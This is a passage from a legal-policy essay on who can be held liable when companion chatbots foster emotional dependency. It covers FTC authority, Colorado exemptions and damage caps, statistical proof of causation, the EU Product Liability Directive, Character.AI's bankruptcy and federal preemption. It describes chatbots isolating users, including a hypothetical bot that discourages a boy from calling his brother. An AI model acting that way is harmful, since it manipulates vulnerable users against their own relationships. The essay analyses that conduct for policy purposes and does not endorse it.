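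State consumer law reaches companies in exempt sectors. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*, Iowa sued Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor covered by HIPAA, partly under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. The Nebraska Attorney General announced that a court had let Nebraska's case against the company go ahead. Iowa's case, though, is about a data breach.

The lack of lawsuits against hospitals over their chatbots is very weak evidence that the chatbots are safe. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. If one user in 100,000 suffered harm serious enough to sue over, Character.AI would have about 200 potential claimants, while a hospital with 2,000 patients using an equally dangerous chatbot would probably have none. Attorneys general also tend to choose large targets.

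### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to protect children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

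The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings as of early December 2026. They may take a while, since its study of social media and video companies began with similar orders in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024.

The FTC began a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies*, 2026). In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents over recent safety incidents. The investigation could result in penalties, but nothing the FTC has confirmed suggests that it focuses on emotional dependency.

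Dependency is difficult for the FTC to address because its 1980 policy on unfairness, like the CFPB's examination manual, doesn't ordinarily count emotional harm. The agency would have an easier case if a chatbot's false statements had cost people money.

### Limits on suing hospitals, banks and schools

The FTC has no general authority over banks, most non-profit organisations, or insurance business that state law regulates. Most American community hospitals are non-profit or government-owned, and public schools are government bodies. The FTC could therefore act against a for-profit hospital chain but not against a non-profit hospital that used the same chatbot. It could pursue the chatbot's supplier in both cases, although the supplier might argue that the hospital had chosen the settings.

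State consumer laws vary in what they exclude. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which the state is using against OpenAI, doesn't apply to banks and insurers under state or federal supervision, or to claims for personal injury or death. Colorado's consumer law has a narrower exclusion, for conduct that complies with a government agency's rules. A hospital could invoke that exclusion by arguing that it complied with HIPAA, but the defence should fail because HIPAA doesn't authorise a chatbot to make patients feel guilty.

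Patients who sue a hospital in Colorado face a lower limit on damages for non-economic harm, such as distress. The state generally caps these damages at $1.5 million in suits filed since 2025, but the malpractice cap under the Health Care Availability Act will rise in steps to only $875,000 by 2029. The lower cap affects claims over emotional dependency more than most injury claims, because an isolated patient's losses are mostly non-economic, while a surgical error leads to economic losses such as bills and lost wages.

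The chatbot law also excludes software used by organisations subject to this same Act, so a hospital may get both the exclusion and the lower cap. But claiming both for a wellness chatbot would put it in an awkward position. The hospital would have described the chatbot as something other than clinical care to stay outside Colorado's psychotherapy law, and would then have to argue that the patient's claim was about health care to get the malpractice cap.

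Families of pupils have the least chance of success. The Colorado Governmental Immunity Act bars most injury claims against public schools, with exceptions such as dangerous buildings and vehicle accidents. A later law added an exception for some violent crimes at school, but none of these exceptions covers a chatbot that isolates a child. The family could sue the supplier, which has no such immunity.

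| Provider in Colorado | Can the FTC act? | Can the attorney general use consumer law? | Can the user sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit hospital | No | Probably | Yes, with a lower cap on damages |
| Bank | No | Yes, within limits that federal banking law sets | Yes, but many bank contracts require arbitration, and a duty to protect feelings is doubtful |
| Public school | No | Probably not | Mostly not |
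| Start-up, including when it supplies the others | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the money to pay |

### Proving that a design caused dependency

A claimant in an American civil case usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that among every 100 people, 25 become dependent on a warm chatbot and 21 on a cold one. That difference is about the size that Kirk and colleagues found in their experiment on warmth, although they measured early signs and not harm. If warmth never prevents dependency, the probability that warmth caused a particular warm-chatbot user's dependency is

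$$\frac{p_{\text{warm}} - p_{\text{cold}}}{p_{\text{warm}}} = \frac{25 - 21}{25} = 16\%.$$

That is well short of 50%. Even the larger gap, about 9 people in 100 when warm versions are combined with emotional topics, gives roughly a third. So a design could make thousands more people dependent without any of them being able to prove their case from statistics alone.

Evidence about the individual can overcome this. Transcripts might show a chatbot discouraging a boy from calling his brother on the same evenings that he stopped calling. But a hospital may not have kept the transcripts, and if the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to test the version he used. A defendant will also point to problems he already had.

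The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that their own updates introduce, which helps with behavioural drift. A hospital that puts its own name on a chatbot may count as the manufacturer. But the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so it would cover depression but might not cover a gradual loss of friends.

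### Liability after harm or duties before it?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability law draws on the knowledge of the supplier, which knows far more about its chatbot than a legislature does. It also costs less, because a court has to examine only the chatbots that hurt someone. And it protects adults, whom Colorado's duty on emotional dependence leaves out. The threat of lawsuits may already have changed behaviour. Giella (2026) notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in 2025. That change followed the first lawsuits by families.

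The low likelihood of lawsuits favours imposing duties on companies before harm occurs, and this seems the most important factor for dependency. People who are attached to a chatbot are probably as slow to sue as they are to complain, and a company that expects few lawsuits has little financial reason to prevent the harm.

Hospitals and banks generally have the assets and insurance to pay damages, but a start-up may not. Character.AI's maker, for example, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", although Dupré notes that the platform was also losing money on its running costs. Bankruptcy normally pauses private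 lawsuits against the company. A state can continue a case to enforce its laws, but it generally has to claim any money alongside other creditors.

According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company has since chosen a buyer for the platform at just over $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. A court hearing on both deals was due on 7 and 8 December. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most earlier claims.

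According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general objected that the company's limits on minors' chats were "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer. They asked for conditions such as proper age checks and crisis safeguards. The company says that no under-18s' accounts will transfer, but the states think it has misclassified many minors as adults. A settlement or promise may end with the company that made it, whereas a statutory duty would apply to any new owner without negotiation.

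Liability is therefore a reasonable backstop for hospitals and banks when a chatbot contributes to a suicide or a ruinous loan, because the harm is visible and the defendant can pay. It is a poor substitute for a duty to notice dependency early. A legislature could combine the two by requiring simple precautions, such as testing how a chatbot responds when users say goodbye, and leaving courts to deal with the harms those precautions don't prevent.

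### Could federal law override state AI laws?

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove many of the state duties that exemptions now limit. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. The order binds federal agencies, not states. EPIC has contested each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC's claim slightly overstates the limits on agencies, which can override state law where Congress has authorised it. But Congress has given no agency that power over AI in general.

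Congress could override state laws but so far hasn't. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override in June 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the proposal as covering state laws related to AI development. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork after the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow. As of early December, Colorado's laws are still on course to take effect in January.

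Which state rules survived an override would depend on its wording. If it covered only AI development, a state could probably still require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, because that rule concerns how a company offers the product. Companies might challenge the duty to prevent simulated dependence, since complying could mean retraining a model.

Under a complete override of state AI laws, the start-up's users would lose the protections of Colorado's chatbot law, which the hospital's patients never had. Licensing, malpractice and general consumer law would probably still apply, since they don't single out AI. Kentucky and the eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on laws of that kind, so their cases could probably continue.
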